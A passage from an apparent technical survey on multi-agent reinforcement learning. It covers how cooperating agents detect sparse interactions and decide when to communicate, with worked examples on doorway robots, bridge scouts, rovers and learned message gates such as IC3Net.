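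Robot 1 now sorts the 20 rewards. Robot 2 was in East on 6 occasions, including all 5 collisions, so Robot 1 adds the joint state (West, East) to its table with all values at 0. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 0.95, and Robot 1's own table gives a value of 0.70 for being in the doorway and 0.60 for the cell next to West. After Robot 1 has tried each move once, the new entries are:

- enter: 0.5 × (−20 + 0.95 × 0.70) = −9.67
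- step aside: 0.5 × (0 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.29

In the next episode, Robot 1 uses only its own table until it reaches West on step 5. It has flagged this cell, so it checks where Robot 2 is. Robot 2 is in East, so Robot 1 steps aside and Robot 2 enters the doorway. On step 6, Robot 1 returns to West as Robot 2 comes through. This incurs no penalty, because only the doorway carries one. On step 7, Robot 1 checks again, finds that Robot 2 is no longer in East, and goes through. Robot 1 has checked Robot 2's position twice and lost two steps, but it has avoided a penalty of 20.

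De Hauwere and colleagues note that one agent can solve a problem before another has detected it. For example, if one robot learns to avoid collisions at a doorway, the other may never flag its own side of the door as needing coordination, because the collisions have stopped. If both robots flag the doorway at the same time, though, both may step aside, return and meet again.

The reduction in communication also comes mainly after learning. To sort its rewards while learning, a robot needs to know where its teammate was each time, even though the teammate's position often turns out not to matter.

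### Conflicts whose penalty comes later

CQ-learning tests only the reward that immediately follows a move. *Solving Delayed Coordination Problems in MAS* (De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé, 2011) shows why this can fail. Two robots that enter a narrow alley from opposite ends receive no penalty until they meet, when it is too late to choose another route. The test flags the place where they meet, but the robots needed to know about each other at the entrance.

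Their answer, Future Coordinating Q-learning or FCQ-learning, looks at all the rewards from a state until the end of the episode. If the robots have already learned their tasks alone, the method works in three stages:

1. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, checks whether a robot's Q-values have changed since it worked alone. Because Q-values include future rewards, they can change at the entrance to the alley even if the penalty comes much later.
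2. Where it finds a change, the robot starts observing its teammate's position and records the total reward it collects by the end of the episode.
3. A Friedman test, which compares several groups of samples, checks whether these totals depend on the teammate's position. If they do, the robot adds the relevant joint states to its table.

Robots without solo experience can skip the first stage, but they must then collect samples for every state and action, most of which are irrelevant.

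The robot can later remove joint states it has added. It keeps a confidence value for each one, which rises when the robot encounters that joint state and falls by a smaller amount when the robot checks for its teammate and finds it somewhere else. If the confidence drops far enough, the robot goes back to using only its own position there. In an example with nine positions per robot, a robot that adds five joint states learns with 14 states instead of 81.

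De Hauwere and colleagues later tested FCQ-learning on tasks where the order of arrival matters. In TunnelToGoal, two robots must reach the same cell. They earn 600 if Robot 1 arrives first and at most 300 otherwise. Collisions carry a penalty of 10. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 10,000 learning episodes, across 20 runs. Shaping means giving robots extra rewards along the way to speed up learning.

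| | No shaping | Shaping towards the goal | Shaping that depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 30.0 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| Reward | 217.8 | 255.6 | 276.7 |
| Collisions per episode | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| States in Robot 2's table | 57.6 | 55.2 | 39.6 |
| Uses of joint information per episode | 6.0 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

Without shaping, FCQ-learning adds joint states that the robots don't need, because the reward for arriving in the right order takes many episodes to influence the Q-values of earlier states. The robots may also learn contradictory behaviour in different joint states.

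The last column shows the best reward and the least use of joint information, but the designer supplied part of the solution. In the joint states, Robot 2 receives extra reward for not getting closer to Robot 1, which encourages it to let Robot 1 go first. FCQ-learning still has to discover where this extra reward applies.

### Negotiating in the marked states

Agents that know which states need coordination must still decide who gives way. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2015) introduces a negotiation method, NegoSI, for this decision. Each robot first learns alone, then marks a move as dangerous if its immediate reward changes when others are present. When a robot chooses a dangerous move, it broadcasts its position and intended action. The robots negotiate if their positions and actions match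 a known conflict or reveal a new one.

Zhou and colleagues work through an example in which two robots stand diagonally next to each other. Robot 1 would be equally happy to go up or right, and Robot 2 to go down or left. Each of these moves is worth −1 to the robot that makes it, and every other move is worth −5 or −10. Two of the four combinations of preferred moves cause a collision, which costs each robot a further 10:

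| | Robot 2 goes down | Robot 2 goes left |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes up** | −1, −1 | −11, −11 |
| **Robot 1 goes right** | −11, −11 | −1, −1 |

Each robot lists the joint actions that are good enough for it. The threshold is the lowest value it can get if it responds as well as possible to the other's move, here −1. The robots exchange lists and keep the joint actions on both, which are (up, down) and (right, left). If the lists have no joint action in common, the robots use a weaker kind of equilibrium that always exists.

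When several joint actions remain, the robots discard those whose total value is below average. They then choose the one whose values are most equal across the robots. In this example the two candidates tie, and the procedure keeps whichever comes first. The robots therefore still need to agree on the order in which they go through the candidates.

NegoSI also gives new joint states better starting values. It adds the values each robot learned alone to those it learned for collisions on an empty grid, so dangerous combinations have lower values from the start. The values in the table above come from this calculation.

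NegoSI needed fewer steps than CQ-learning on three of the six small maps and more on the other three. Its largest gain was on the Pentagon map, where it took 10.3 steps, CQ-learning took 15.3, and the fewest possible was 8. NegoSI took longer to run on all six maps because the robots had to search for equilibria.

In a simulated warehouse where two robots each had 30 tasks, NegoSI finished in 449.9 steps and 2,227 seconds, compared with 456.9 steps and 3,606 seconds for CQ-learning. Zhou and colleagues estimate that learning values for every joint state and action of three warehouse robots would require 4,291 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 2 megabytes for NegoSI or CQ-learning.

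NegoSI detects conflicts from immediate rewards, so it can't look ahead as FCQ-learning does. It marks a move as a conflict after a single changed reward, which suits the fixed rewards in these tests but would produce many false alarms if rewards varied at random. Robots also add the positions of every robot involved in the broadcast, including some that don't matter. Zhou and colleagues suggest limiting the communication range to reduce this problem.

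### Rare interactions as anomalies

All these methods require agents to visit the same state many times to collect samples, but in a StarCraft battle, the same combination of unit positions and health may never recur. *Multi-Agent Sparse Interaction Modeling is An Anomaly Detection Problem* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the separate tests with a prediction model.

For each agent, they train a neural network to predict its next local state and reward from its current local state and action. Most of the training data comes from moments when the agent could have been alone, so the network learns what normally happens then. When another agent interferes, the prediction is worse. The interaction score is the sum of the squared errors:

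D = (ŝ′ − s′)² + (r̂ − r)²

Here ŝ′ and r̂ are the predictions, and s′ and r are what happened.

The agents receive this score as an extra reward during training, so they explore interactive states more often. Li and colleagues report that the method identified these states in a simple hallway task and learned well on three StarCraft maps. However, a high score shows only that something unusual happened, which could be a rare random event. If interactions are common, the network will learn to predict them and the score will fall. The extra reward could also lead robots into a crowded passage they would do better to avoid.

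### Measuring one agent's influence on another

Some recent methods ask directly whether an agent's action makes a difference to a teammate. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a learned model to predict what follows agent i's real action and what would follow if it had acted differently, and they compare the predictions. They keep the current state and the other agents' current actions fixed, replace only agent i's action, and let all the agents follow their usual policies from then on. The influence score is

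cᵢ = Σ_h w_h × (average over teammates j of d_{j,h})

where d_{j,h} is the average difference in teammate j's predicted state h steps later and w_h is the weight for that step. Most of their experiments use 64 alternative actions.

This comparison avoids a problem with statistics that measure how often two agents' actions go together. Two cars may brake at the same moment because both see a red light, although neither influences the other. These statistics can also miss coordination, because agents that coordinate through their environment can show little dependence between their actions, as *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) points out.

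Recent methods differ in where they look for the effect:

- *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, measures how the predicted next action of one vehicle changes with the action of another.
- *MIR* (2025) measures changes in another agent's observations. In its example, one agent must unlock a door before the other can reach the goal.
- *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation* (2026) estimates the combined effect of all the other agents on a shared object, without estimating each agent's action.

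Delayed effects are a problem here too, and Yu and colleagues prove that a score covering only the next step can miss them entirely. On three StarCraft maps, their agents won 82.5% of battles when the score covered one step and 88.8% when it covered three. But the model's errors grow with each further step, and the win rate fell to 74.7% at eight steps and 68.2% at ten, both below the 75.6% of a standard algorithm without the influence bonus.

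An agent can also influence its teammates without helping them, for example by getting in their way. Yu and colleagues reduce the bonus when a step worsens the team's prospects. Without this correction, the average return in Predator-Prey fell from 57.6 to 47.3. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related failure in a task with two boxes. A bonus for joint influence on any part of the state made the agents affect the boxes more, but they also spent effort influencing one another's positions, which the task didn't require. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines influence with an estimate of how much each part of the state matters to the team's return.

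MAGIC uses its influence score only to train better policies and removes the whole module after training. A high score shows that an agent's action affects a teammate's future, but not that the teammate would benefit from a message about that action.

### When interactions are not few, local and visible

The methods that add joint states work best when interactions occur in few places and produce clear changes in reward. To see what happens otherwise, suppose two pumps draw water from the same pipe. A pump earns 1.0 per step at high speed and 0.9 at low speed, but if both run at high speed, the pressure drops and each loses 0.15. Each pump learns alone to run at high speed, so together they earn 1.7 per step. They would earn 1.9 if one ran at low speed.

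Suppose each pump has 21 possible states and the pressure drop is the same in all of them. If random variation in the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 samples has a standard error of 0.22, so a loss of 0.15 is hard to detect. A pump would need about 180 samples from a state before the loss reached two standard errors. With fewer samples it will usually flag nothing, although the team loses about 10% of its possible reward at every step. With enough samples it will flag all 21 states and may add all 441 joint states to its table. The method doesn't find a small interaction area in either case because there isn't one. The pumps could avoid the loss without any messages if they agreed in advance which one should run at low speed.

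Weak influence between agents can be harmless even when it is present everywhere. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen, 2025) provides a way to measure it. The value of a team's policy can be split into a separate part for each agent only if the team's transition probabilities are not "entangled", a term Chen uses by analogy with quantum physics. If they are entangled, the degree of entanglement limits the error from splitting the value anyway. For a widely used class of policies that rank agents by a priority number, this error grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents. With 100 times as many agents, the bound is only 10 times as large, so the bound per agent shrinks. The bound covers only the error in estimating a policy's value, so a better, coordinated policy may still exist.

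If interactions are frequent but local, agents may need to see only what is nearby. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) studies teams whose members affect each other only at close range. It proves that the gap between the best policy with limited vision and the best policy with full information shrinks exponentially as the agents see further.

When agents have a limited range of vision, though, one can be affected by something that only its teammate can see. In an example from *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025), two agents separate and later meet at a square, where they earn a reward only if both are in the same internal state. The agent on the left expects both to choose state 1. But the agent on the right has seen a third agent, and overlapping with it in state 1 would bring a penalty of 500, so it switches to state 2. The agent on the left can't see the third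 agent and receives no message about it, so the two arrive in different states and earn no reward.

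## What a message is worth

One message from the agent on the right, announcing its switch to state 2, would have let the agent on the left switch as well. The value of a message is the expected team return if the agent sends it, minus the expected return if the agent stays silent. If sending carries a penalty C, not included in these returns, the agent should send the message when its value exceeds C.

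An agent has to estimate this value without knowing its teammate's situation. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, average over the possibilities. For agent i in local state sᵢ, the value of exchanging states with agent j is

Σ_{sⱼ} P(sⱼ) [V*(sᵢ, sⱼ) − V(sᵢ, sⱼ)]

P(sⱼ) is the probability that agent j is now in state sⱼ, given its state at the last exchange and the plan it has followed since. V is the return if both agents keep their current plans, and V* is the return if they learn each other's states and replan.

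### A scout and two bridges

A scout can see which of two bridges is open, but its partner can't. The left bridge is open with probability 0.8 and the right one otherwise. The team gets a reward of 10 if both agents take the open bridge and 0 if they don't, and sending a message subtracts 3 from the reward. The scout could follow any of four rules, and its partner knows which.

| The scout sends | After silence, the partner goes | Average number of messages | Average return after costs |
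|---|---|---|---|
| never | left | 0 | 8 |
| always | – | 1 | 7 |
| only if the left bridge is open | right | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| only if the right bridge is open | left | 0.2 | 9.4 |

Under the last rule, the partner reads silence as "left". The partner always knows which bridge is open, just as if the scout always sent a message, but the scout sends one only a fifth of the time. The third rule is equally informative but uses more messages, because the scout sends one in the more common case.

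To find the best rule, the scout works out the message's value after looking. If the right bridge is open, a message raises the return from 0 to 10, so its value is 10 and the scout should send it. If the left bridge is open, the partner will go left anyway, so the value is 0. Before the scout looks, the average value is only 0.2 × 10 = 2. A scout that had to choose in advance between always and never sending should therefore never send.

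In this example, silence only confirms what the partner would have done anyway, but in other cases it can change the partner's choice. Suppose there is also a ferry that always runs and earns the team 9 if both agents take it. Without messages, they would take the ferry, because the left bridge earns only 8 on average. If the scout sends a message only when the right bridge is open, the partner knows from silence that the left bridge is open, and both cross there for 10. The average return is again 9.4. This works only if both agents know the rule, because a partner that hadn't learned it would respond to silence by taking the ferry alone.

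Now leave out the ferry and suppose that the radio loses a fraction q of all messages. The scout pays for lost messages too and doesn't find out whether they arrived. A partner that hears nothing still goes left, so the team earns

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [10(1 − q) − 3] = 9.4 − 2q

The value of the message falls from 10 to 10(1 − q), which equals the cost when q is 0.7. If the radio loses more than 70% of messages, the scout should stay silent and accept an average of 8. Sending a second copy straight away is never worthwhile in this example. It raises the chance that at least one copy arrives by q(1 − q), which is at most a quarter, so it adds at most 2.5, less than the cost of 3. Losses also make silence less informative. If half of all messages go missing, a partner that hears nothing can be only 89% sure that the left bridge is open.

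### Separate plans between exchanges

The bridge problem involves a single decision. In a longer task, the value of a message also depends on everything the agents do afterwards, including sending later messages. Goldman and Zilberstein make this manageable by giving each agent a local plan that lasts until one of them initiates an exchange. The exchange reduces the team's reward by C once and reveals both local states. The agents then start new plans from a state they both know.

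They assume transition and observation independence. Goldman and Zilberstein had already shown that exchanging local observations is enough for optimal control under these assumptions, so the agents have to decide when to communicate but not what to say.

Since both agents know the full state whenever they start new plans, choosing the next pair of plans is an ordinary MDP in which each "action" is a pair of plans. This MDP is hard to solve because there are so many possible plans. Goldman and Zilberstein give three algorithms, which differ in the plans they allow.

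| Allowed local plans | What the algorithm finds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan that ends in a message | The best pair of plans for every known state | More than exponential |
| Heading for one of a given set of local goals for k steps | The best goals and the best k for every known state | Polynomial in the number of states |
| Plans that a designer has already fixed | When to communicate next, as if only one exchange were possible | Polynomial |

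The first algorithm quickly becomes impractical. For two robots on a grid of 100 cells and a task of T steps, each round of the search may add 36 to the power 100^(T−1) candidates, which is 36¹⁰⁰ when T is 2. The second algorithm is optimal only among the plans it allows, and the third is not guaranteed to be optimal over several exchanges. If the agents interfere with each other, the second algorithm still applies, with a loss of at most 2TΔ, where Δ is the most that one agent's choice of goal can add to the other's costs.

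Goldman and Zilberstein tested the second algorithm on two machines, one making cereal and the other making boxes for it. Each machine's work takes 1 point off the score per step for ten steps, and each exchange carries a further penalty. When that penalty was 1 point and each machine succeeded in 20% of its attempts, planned exchanges gave an average score of −19.6, compared with −27.0 for an exchange at every step. When the penalty was 0.1, communicating at every step did slightly better in two of the three settings. With a penalty of 10 and a success rate of 80%, planned exchanges scored −81.8 and constant exchanges −111.0. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the machines' work takes off at most 20 points, so a silent pair could not have scored below −20. Goldman and Zilberstein did not test a silent pair in this task.

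They tested the third algorithm on two robots that try to meet as soon as possible on a 10-by-10 grid. The robots head for the midpoint between them and choose a new midpoint whenever they tell each other their positions. They wait longer to communicate when they are further apart and when the penalty for a message is higher. If 40% of moves succeed and the robots are 5 cells apart, they communicate at step 4 when the penalty is 1 and at step 9 when it is 10.

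When only 20% of moves succeeded and each message carried a penalty of 1, the robots exchanged positions 6.7 times on average and scored −63.8. Robots that shared their positions at every step without penalty exchanged them 31.4 times and scored −62.9. These scores seem to leave out the message penalty. If they included it, the first pair would have met sooner than robots that always knew each other's position, which would be unlikely. The reduction in messages is therefore clearer than the improvement in total score after penalties.

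The comparison with silent robots is also doubtful. Goldman and Zilberstein calculate a score of −104.9 for the silent robots, which is consistent with them starting 18 cells apart. From that distance, even robots with free messages would need at least 45 steps on average and score −90 at best, so the communicating robots apparently started closer together.

### Valuing each message as if it were the last

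The third algorithm uses a common shortcut called the myopic assumption. An agent calculates the value of sending a message now as if no other agent would send one and no messages could be sent later. Becker and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the calculation takes time polynomial in the number of local states but still exponential in the number of agents.

The shortcut can make a team communicate too little. Suppose two scouts each see a flag that is equally likely to be red or white. If the flags match, the left bridge is open; otherwise the right bridge is. A traveller who sees neither flag earns the team 10 by taking the open bridge, so a guess earns 5 on average. Learning the colour of one flag leaves the chances even, so either message alone is worth nothing, but both together raise the return to 10. If each message reduces the return by 2, the team could earn 6 by sending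 both. But each scout values its own message at zero, so both stay silent and the team earns 5 on average.

This failure can't occur in Becker and colleagues' model, where one agent's decision to communicate makes every agent broadcast its state. Their agents make the opposite mistake and communicate too much. In their example, Alice goes shopping while Bob starts cooking. A myopic Bob would keep phoning to ask whether the shop had run out of something. He could instead infer from Alice's silence that it hadn't, since she would call if it had.

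In a numerical version, Rover 1 is equally likely to collect a rock of type A or type B, and Rover 2 plans to collect an A. The team earns 12 if the types match and 2 if they don't, so when Rover 1 finds a B, telling Rover 2 is worth 10. Rover 2 doesn't know what Rover 1 has found, so it values an exchange at 0.5 × 10 = 5. If each exchange carries a penalty of 4.5, Rover 2 always starts one, although half the time nothing needs to change, and the team earns 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. If the penalty rises to 5, Rover 2 no longer expects to gain from asking and stops. Rover 1 still reports every B, so the team averages 12 − 0.5 × 5 = 9.5, which is more than it earned with the smaller penalty.

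The cause is double counting. Becker and colleagues draw up a table with a row for each state of agent 1 and a column for each state of agent 2. Each entry is the net gain from communicating in that joint state, weighted by the state's probability. A myopic agent 1 communicates if its row sums to more than zero, and agent 2 does the same with its column. In their example, one row and one column share an entry of 4. The rest of the row sums to −2 and the rest of the column to −3, so the totals are 2 and 1 and both agents communicate. But the team gains the 4 only once, so its total is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than if neither agent had communicated. If only agent 1 communicates, the team gains 2.

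The remedy is to choose the rows and columns together and count each entry once. Finding the best combination can take exponential time, but a simple search can find, in polynomial time, a combination that neither agent can improve alone.

Myopic agents may also communicate too early, when waiting a step would let one exchange do the work of two. Becker and colleagues therefore compare the net value of communicating now with the expected net value of being able to communicate one step later:

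Σ_{sᵢ′} P(sᵢ′) max(0, net value in sᵢ′)

The maximum is there because an agent that waits may learn something that makes the exchange unnecessary. The agent waits if waiting has the higher value.

Their full method combines both corrections and looks several steps ahead. In a simulation of two rovers over six steps, it achieved a higher return than the myopic rule, and its return fell smoothly as the penalty for each message increased. Without any lookahead, it took about 50% longer to compute than the myopic rule, which took 11 seconds.

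Another simulation has two satellites that earn a bonus for scanning a site at the same moment. When the first satellite finishes its initial scan, it has to decide whether to wait for the second. Under the myopic rule it communicated too often, although an exchange is useful only if the second satellite also finishes early. The corrected method did better at every message cost, except when the cost was zero or too high for messages to be useful.

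The agents still choose their movements from plans that assume no further communication, so they may avoid a joint task that would be worth attempting only with a later message. As a result, even looking ahead to the end of the task doesn't guarantee the best joint policy.

In *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability*, Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) extend the calculation to Dec-POMDPs, where an agent must also estimate what its teammates believe before and after a message. They attribute over-communication to the same two oversights: a myopic agent doesn't consider that it could wait or that a teammate could start the exchange.

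### Paying to ask

Sometimes the agent that needs information must ask for it and take the penalty for communicating. In *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2000), an agent takes a penalty to learn another agent's local state. Asking and telling can have very different values. In the bridge problem, the partner would have to take a penalty of 3 before knowing whether the answer mattered. Asking would bring the team 7, so the partner should never ask, whereas a scout that volunteers the information brings the team 9.4. Asking makes more sense when the receiver can tell that it needs to know something, as a robot beside the doorway can.

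In *QueryPOMDP*, Melo, Spaan and Witwicki work out when such a robot should query its teammate. At each step the robot chooses a move and decides whether to send a query, which returns the teammate's position if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The robot plans as in LAPSI, except that querying is an additional action with a penalty. A standard POMDP solver weighs this penalty against the collisions that an answer could prevent, including how the answer would affect later moves and queries.

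In the doorway problem, a robot that can query without penalty does so in almost every cell it passes through. With a penalty of 0.3 per query, it queries only in the cells just before the door. Adding up the per-cell frequencies reported in *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs*, by Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, gives about 7.7 queries per run without the penalty and 1.3 with it. These figures are for robots whose moves sometimes fail. If every move succeeds, Robot 2 is easier to predict, and the paper reports an average of only 0.1 queries with the penalty.

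Melo and colleagues then let both robots plan this way on eight maps. Each query carried a penalty of 0.1. Queries succeeded 80% of the time near places where the robots could collide and always failed elsewhere. The table shows the average discounted reward over 100 runs on four of the maps.

| Map | Never ask | Ask every step | Ask every second step | Choose when to ask | Free full information |
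|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | −1.834 | 1.961 | −0.069 | 5.132 | 5.787 |
| Map 2 | 0.900 | 2.248 | 1.097 | 3.598 | 5.253 |
| Pentagon | 5.641 | 5.038 | 5.578 | 6.444 | 7.606 |
| CIT | 5.306 | 3.286 | 4.306 | 5.260 | 5.305 |

On Map 1, asking every second step was worse than asking every step, presumably because a robot can need the answer on a step when it isn't scheduled to ask. On the CIT map, where robots rarely get in each other's way, robots that chose when to ask did about as well as those that never asked.

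The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of planned queries. Robots on a fixed schedule also incur the penalty for queries in places where none can succeed, and after a failed query they act as if they were alone. A robot that queried on schedule but kept a belief about its teammate would probably lose less.

The method has each robot plan as if the other already knew everything, so it doesn't allow for a teammate that is uncertain and may need to ask. Melo and colleagues expect this to matter little when interactions are rare. In their firefighting task, where queries return no information, the agents correctly stopped asking and scored −7.679, close to the optimum of −7.176.

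### Planning from what everyone knows

A method that optimizes communication and actions together must account for what the agents can infer from each silence. *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2021) does this for two agents that each see their own local state and don't affect each other's movements. If either agent decides to communicate, both reveal their states and the team incurs a penalty ρ.

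Sudhakara and colleagues prove that an agent can forget its own past states and actions without loss. It needs only its current state and the common information, which consists of everything the agents have exchanged and when each chose to communicate. They then imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information. Because the coordinator doesn't know which bridge is open, it gives the scout a rule, called a prescription, such as "send if the right bridge is open, otherwise stay silent". After the scout has sent or stayed silent, the coordinator gives both agents a second prescription, which covers their actions.

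The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a belief about the agents' states, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. No real coordinator has to exist, because both agents have the common information and can each work out the same prescriptions. The lowest expected cost before the communication decision is

V(π) = min over sending rules of [ρ × P(someone sends) + P(silence) × V⁺(π after silence) + Σ P(someone sends and the states are x₁, x₂) × V⁺(x₁, x₂)]

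Here π is the coordinator's belief, and V⁺ is the lowest expected cost after the agents have communicated or stayed silent. The coordinator knows the sending rule, so it updates its belief even when nobody sends, and the middle term includes this information.

In the bridge problem, count a missed reward as a loss of 10 and each message as a loss of 3. If the scout never sends a message, the team's belief that the left bridge is open stays at 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the scout always sends one, the loss is 3. If it sends one only when the right bridge is open, the team can infer from silence that the left bridge is open. The team then never misses the reward, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Subtracting these losses from 10 gives the values 8, 7 and 9.4 found earlier.

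Sudhakara and colleagues tested the method on two defenders, each guarding a site. At each step, a safe site comes under attack with probability 0.3, and defending a site under attack ends the attack with probability 0.6. The team loses 20 for each step with at least one site under attack, and a further 150 if both defenders act at once, so they need to take turns. The table gives the total discounted cost, so lower is better.

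| Cost of an exchange | Best joint policy | Never communicate | Always communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

At a message cost of 2, choosing when to communicate still saves about 9, even though constant communication is already worse than none. A designer who compared only constant communication with none would switch the channel off. Up to a cost of 4, the best policy's total rises by about 2.6 for each unit of message cost, compared with 10.3 for constant communication. These figures are consistent with a policy that protects the sites as well as constant communication does, with about a quarter of the total message cost.

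The method also handles limits on communication, such as a minimum or maximum time between exchanges or a cap on their total number. The coordinator tracks the time since the last exchange and the number of exchanges so far, and rules out any prescription that would break a limit. Later work gives general bounds on how much a team loses when such limits force it to share information rarely.

*Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2024) includes lost messages in its main model and lets the cost of an exchange depend on the agents' states. Each agent learns that the other tried to communicate even if the data never arrives. With such a radio, losses would do no harm in the bridge problem, because the partner would know to go right from the attempt alone. The results don't directly cover a radio like the one in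 the earlier calculation, where the partner can't tell that a lost message was sent.

The main obstacle is the number of prescriptions, which grows exponentially with the number of local states. An agent with 21 possible positions and four possible moves has 2²¹ (about 2 million) sending rules and 4²¹ (about 4 trillion) movement rules. Marcotte, Wang and colleagues note that most methods that directly calculate a message's effect on team reward are limited to a few agents, states and actions. For larger problems, designers can restrict the prescriptions to a compact form or train neural networks to estimate what a message is worth, but either way they lose the guarantee of an optimal policy.

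## Learned rules for when to send

Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to decide when an agent should send a message. Some use a gate that makes a yes-or-no choice at every step. Others rank the agents and let only a few send, and still others calculate a quantity that triggers a message when it crosses a threshold.

### A gate trained by trial and error

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate to CommNet, an earlier design in which every agent sends a message at every step. In their system, IC3Net, each agent has a neural network with memory, whose internal state h is a list of 128 numbers that summarises what the agent has observed. The agent also uses this list as its message. Agent j receives

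cⱼ = C × (1/(J − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} gᵢhᵢ

J is the number of agents, C is a learned matrix, and gᵢ is 1 if agent i sends and 0 if it stays silent. A silent teammate is therefore treated as sending a message of zeros. If only one of four teammates sends, its message is divided by four.

A small network outputs the probability p that the agent sends. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the result. A yes-or-no gate blocks this calculation. Suppose the gate opens whenever p is above 0.5. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.61 leaves the gate open and the result unchanged, so the slope is zero. At exactly 0.5 the result jumps, so the slope is undefined. Backpropagation therefore gives no indication of whether p should go up or down.

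Singh and colleagues get round this with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that treats sending as one more action to try. The agent chooses at random with probability p, and the training procedure makes choices more likely if a better return than usual followed them. If z is the network's output and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the update is

z ← z + α (R − b)(g − p)

Here R is the return, b is a baseline such as the average return, and α is the step size. Suppose p is 0.6 and the team earns 8 on average if the agent sends and 7 if it doesn't, so b is 7.6. Then z rises by 0.4 × 0.4 × α = 0.16α after sending and by (−0.6) × (−0.6) × α = 0.36α after silence. Weighted by the probabilities of sending and silence, the average rise is 0.24α, which is α times the slope of the expected return, and the method doesn't require the slope of the gate.

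The drawback is that the updates are noisy. If other events make the return vary with a standard deviation of 5, a single update has a standard deviation of about 2.4α, ten times the expected update. Averaging over about 100 trials only reduces the noise to the size of the expected update.

Relaxed sampling, often called Gumbel-softmax, avoids the jump instead. During training it replaces g with a number between 0 and 1:

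g̃ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z + ξ)/τ))

ξ is random noise from a logistic distribution, which makes g̃ exceed one half with probability p. Since g̃ changes smoothly with z, backpropagation works. The temperature τ controls how close g̃ is to a real yes or no. With p = 0.6 and ξ = 0, a temperature of 1 lets through 60% of the message's strength, and a temperature of 0.1 lets through 98%. At high temperatures, receivers train on partial messages that they will never get during execution. At low temperatures, the slope is almost zero for most draws. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning*, report that they tried approximate gradients for a similar gate without success.

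In the original 2018 experiments, ten IC3Net predators on a 20-by-20 grid finished Predator-Prey in 52.4 steps on average, compared with 76.5 for CommNet and 75.0 for agents that couldn't communicate. The gate may not explain the improvement, because IC3Net also trains each agent on its own reward, while CommNet uses the team's average. In Traffic Junction, Singh and colleagues fixed every gate open, so withholding messages can't explain why IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of medium-difficulty runs, compared with 54.3% for CommNet.

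The Predator-Prey result has also been hard to repeat. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) ran IC3Net with what the paper describes as the original settings, but it took about 75 steps. Kaman suspects that the original team tuned the system in ways it didn't report.

### Why the gate stays open

Singh and colleagues examined the gate in three versions of Predator-Prey. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, and its reward after that depends on n, the number of predators already there:

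- In the cooperative version it earns 0.05 × n per step, so a second arrival doubles the first predator's reward.
- In the mixed version it earns 0.05, whoever else arrives.
- In the competitive version it earns 0.05 / n, so a second arrival halves the first predator's reward.

In the competitive version, predators rarely sent messages, and they stopped once they had reached the prey. In the cooperative version, they sent messages almost all the time. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, since this also speeds up training. Canesse and colleagues found that the gate stayed effectively open in their own fully cooperative tasks, so every agent sent messages to every other agent.

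This is the main objection to learned gates, because most teams in this field are fully cooperative. The training worked as intended, but the agents got no reward for staying silent. Pynadath and Tambe proved that when messages carry no penalty, no policy can outperform sending everything. If a designer wants agents to stay silent, training has to account for the channel's limited capacity in some form.

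### A price or a limit

The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward each time an agent sends a message, so that sending increases the reward only when the message is worth more than λ. In an invented example, an agent sees something new on 20 of every 100 steps, and a message is worth 0.5 on those steps and 0.02 on the others.

| Price per message | Messages per 100 steps |
|---|---|
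| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

Any penalty per message between 0.02 and 0.5 gives a sensible result, but the designer doesn't know this range in advance. If the rewards in a new task are a tenth as large, messages that were worth 0.5 and 0.02 are now worth 0.05 and 0.002, and the penalty of 0.1 that worked before stops the agent from sending either. If every message is worth about 0.3, the agent always sends at a penalty of 0.29 and never sends at 0.31.

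A penalty on sending can also hurt learning early in training, when receivers can't yet interpret messages and sending them brings no benefit. The gate may close before the receivers have learned to use the messages.

A designer who knows how much the channel can carry can set a limit instead, such as a share B of steps on which an agent may send. The training procedure then adjusts the price until the agent meets the limit. This adjustable price is called a Lagrange multiplier:

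λ ← max(0, λ + η (m − B))

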